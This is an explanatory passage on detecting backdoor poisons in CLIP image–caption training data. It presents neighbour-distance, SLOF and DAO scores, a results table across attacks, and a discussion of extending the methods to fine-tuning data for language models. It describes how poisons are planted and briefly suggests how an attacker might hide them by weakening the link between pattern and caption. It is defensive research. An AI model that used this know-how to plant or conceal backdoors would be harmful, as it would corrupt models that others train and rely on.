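Models such as CLIP learn from images with captions, and hardly any two captions are the same. If the label test treated each caption as a label, an image's 50 nearest neighbours would usually have 50 different labels, none matching its own, so the test would remove nearly every example. Methods that compare an image with the average of its class also fail, because there are no classes to average.

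One solution is to replace exact agreement with similarity between captions, as TraceGuard does. The other is to ignore the captions' wording and measure only how close an example's neighbours are. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested several such measures in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*. The simplest, written $d_k(q)$, is the distance from an example q to its k-th nearest neighbour. A large distance means the example is isolated.

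Some clean pictures are isolated too, because they show something rare. The simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) allows for this by comparing q with its own neighbours:

$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)} ,$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the k nearest neighbours. If q has its k-th neighbour at a distance of 0.9 and its neighbours have theirs at 0.6, the score is 1.5. If the neighbours' distance is also 0.9, the whole region is sparse and the score is only 1.

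A third measure, dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO), raises each of these ratios to the power of the estimated number of dimensions in which the data spread out around the neighbour. In ten dimensions, a ball with 1.5 times the radius has about 58 times the volume, so a modest difference in distance can mean a very large difference in density.

### Why small random batches help

Backdoor images tend to form a tight group, so they should look crowded rather than isolated. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by searching for neighbours only within a random batch of about a thousand examples.

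Their dataset, CC3M, contained 2.3 million pictures with captions. At a poison rate of 0.01%, about 230 of them are poisons. In the whole dataset, each poison might have 229 others right beside it. In a batch of 1,024, the chance that a given poison is the only one is

$$0.9999^{1023} \approx 0.90 .$$

If a batch contains only one poisoned picture, its neighbours in the batch are all clean and far from it. Searching within a batch also takes less computation. Scoring all the pictures took 15 minutes on four graphics cards, whereas searching the whole dataset would mean comparing about 2.6 trillion pairs.

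Detection gets harder as poisons become more common. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a poison shares its batch with one other poison on average. At 10% it shares its batch with about 100, so k would have to be larger than that for its nearest neighbours to include clean samples. Huang and colleagues report that the measures still find poisons at 10%.

Unlike Deep k-NN, this approach relies on a model trained on the poisoned data, which has learned to separate the backdoor images from the rest. In an outside network's features, an image with a small patch might look normal. Because the approach depends on the model learning this separation, an attacker might hide the poisons by weakening the link between pattern and caption, as Qi and colleagues did with class labels.

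### Results for image–caption pairs

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on ten poisoned versions of CC3M, using either a ResNet-50 or a vision transformer (ViT) as the image encoder. The table covers five of the attacks. The detection scores are AUROC in percent, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | ResNet-50: attack success | ResNet-50: distance | ResNet-50: SLOF | ViT: attack success | ViT: distance | ViT: SLOF |
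|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 100% | 99.75 | 99.86 | 99.8% | 98.48 | 96.42 |
| Small patch, captions unchanged | 95.0% | 96.75 | 97.10 | 19.0% | 69.22 | 71.48 |
| Blended picture | 75.9% | 99.82 | 99.88 | 95.8% | 99.68 | 88.43 |
| Three patterns, several poison classes | 74.7% | 98.50 | 98.74 | 36.2% | 78.28 | 86.16 |
| One chosen image | 100% | 99.96 | 99.96 | 100% | 95.71 | 98.51 |

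In the last attack, the attacker adds copies of one picture with many captions that mention a banana. Without the random batches, the distance between these identical copies would be zero.

With ResNet-50, all the scores are high, and the plain distance does almost as well as the more elaborate measures. DAO and SLOF never differed by more than 0.04 points. Results with the vision transformer vary more. The plain distance beat SLOF in five of the ten attacks and lost in the other five. Detection was weakest on two attacks that the transformer also learned poorly, and this method has trouble finding an image that the model hasn't learned to treat differently. Huang and colleagues recommend using a ResNet-50 to clean the data and then training any model on what is left.

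A competing method that looks for examples with unusually low training loss scored between 24 and 65. An example's loss is a noisy signal in this type of training because it depends partly on which other examples are in the same batch.

Even a good ranking gives low precision when poisons are this rare. Huang and colleagues removed the most suspicious 10% of the data, about 230,000 pairs, and trained new ResNet-50 models on the rest. The attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, except for the photo-filter pattern and the attack with three patterns and several poison classes, which succeeded slightly more often. But the data contained only 230 poisons, so at most one in a thousand of the removed pairs was a poison. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, but it was only about 17% to begin with. Removing 1% of the data was enough for the small patch.

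Removing many of the clean pairs probably did little harm. The highest-scoring pictures included placeholders for images that were no longer available, still paired with the original captions. They also included 798 similar pictures of birthday candles shaped like numbers, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues suspected that the candle pictures had accidentally created a backdoor. They reconstructed a pattern from their own model that made it put 92% of ImageNet test pictures into the candle category. The same procedure worked on 99% of the pictures with a public model trained on a larger collection. The measure therefore finds groups of examples that affect a model out of proportion to their number, whether or not anyone planted them.

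### Text for language models

The examples used to fine-tune a language model usually consist of a prompt and a response. Responses are free text, so there are no labels for the vote to count here either. A defender could in principle use the same two substitutes, either by turning prompts and responses into vectors and checking whether similar prompts have similar responses, or by looking for examples that are isolated in a random batch.

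The results for images may not carry over to text. Two good answers to the same question can differ widely, so disagreement between neighbours is weaker evidence of poisoning than a wrong class label. A planted phrase can also be only a few words in a long prompt, and may barely change the embedding from a general text encoder. A model fine-tuned on the suspect data might respond to the phrase more strongly, as CLIP did to the patch, but the defender would have to train on the poisons first. Han and colleagues say SAGE would need a separate evaluation on other kinds of data, and Hou and colleagues leave text and speech to future work.
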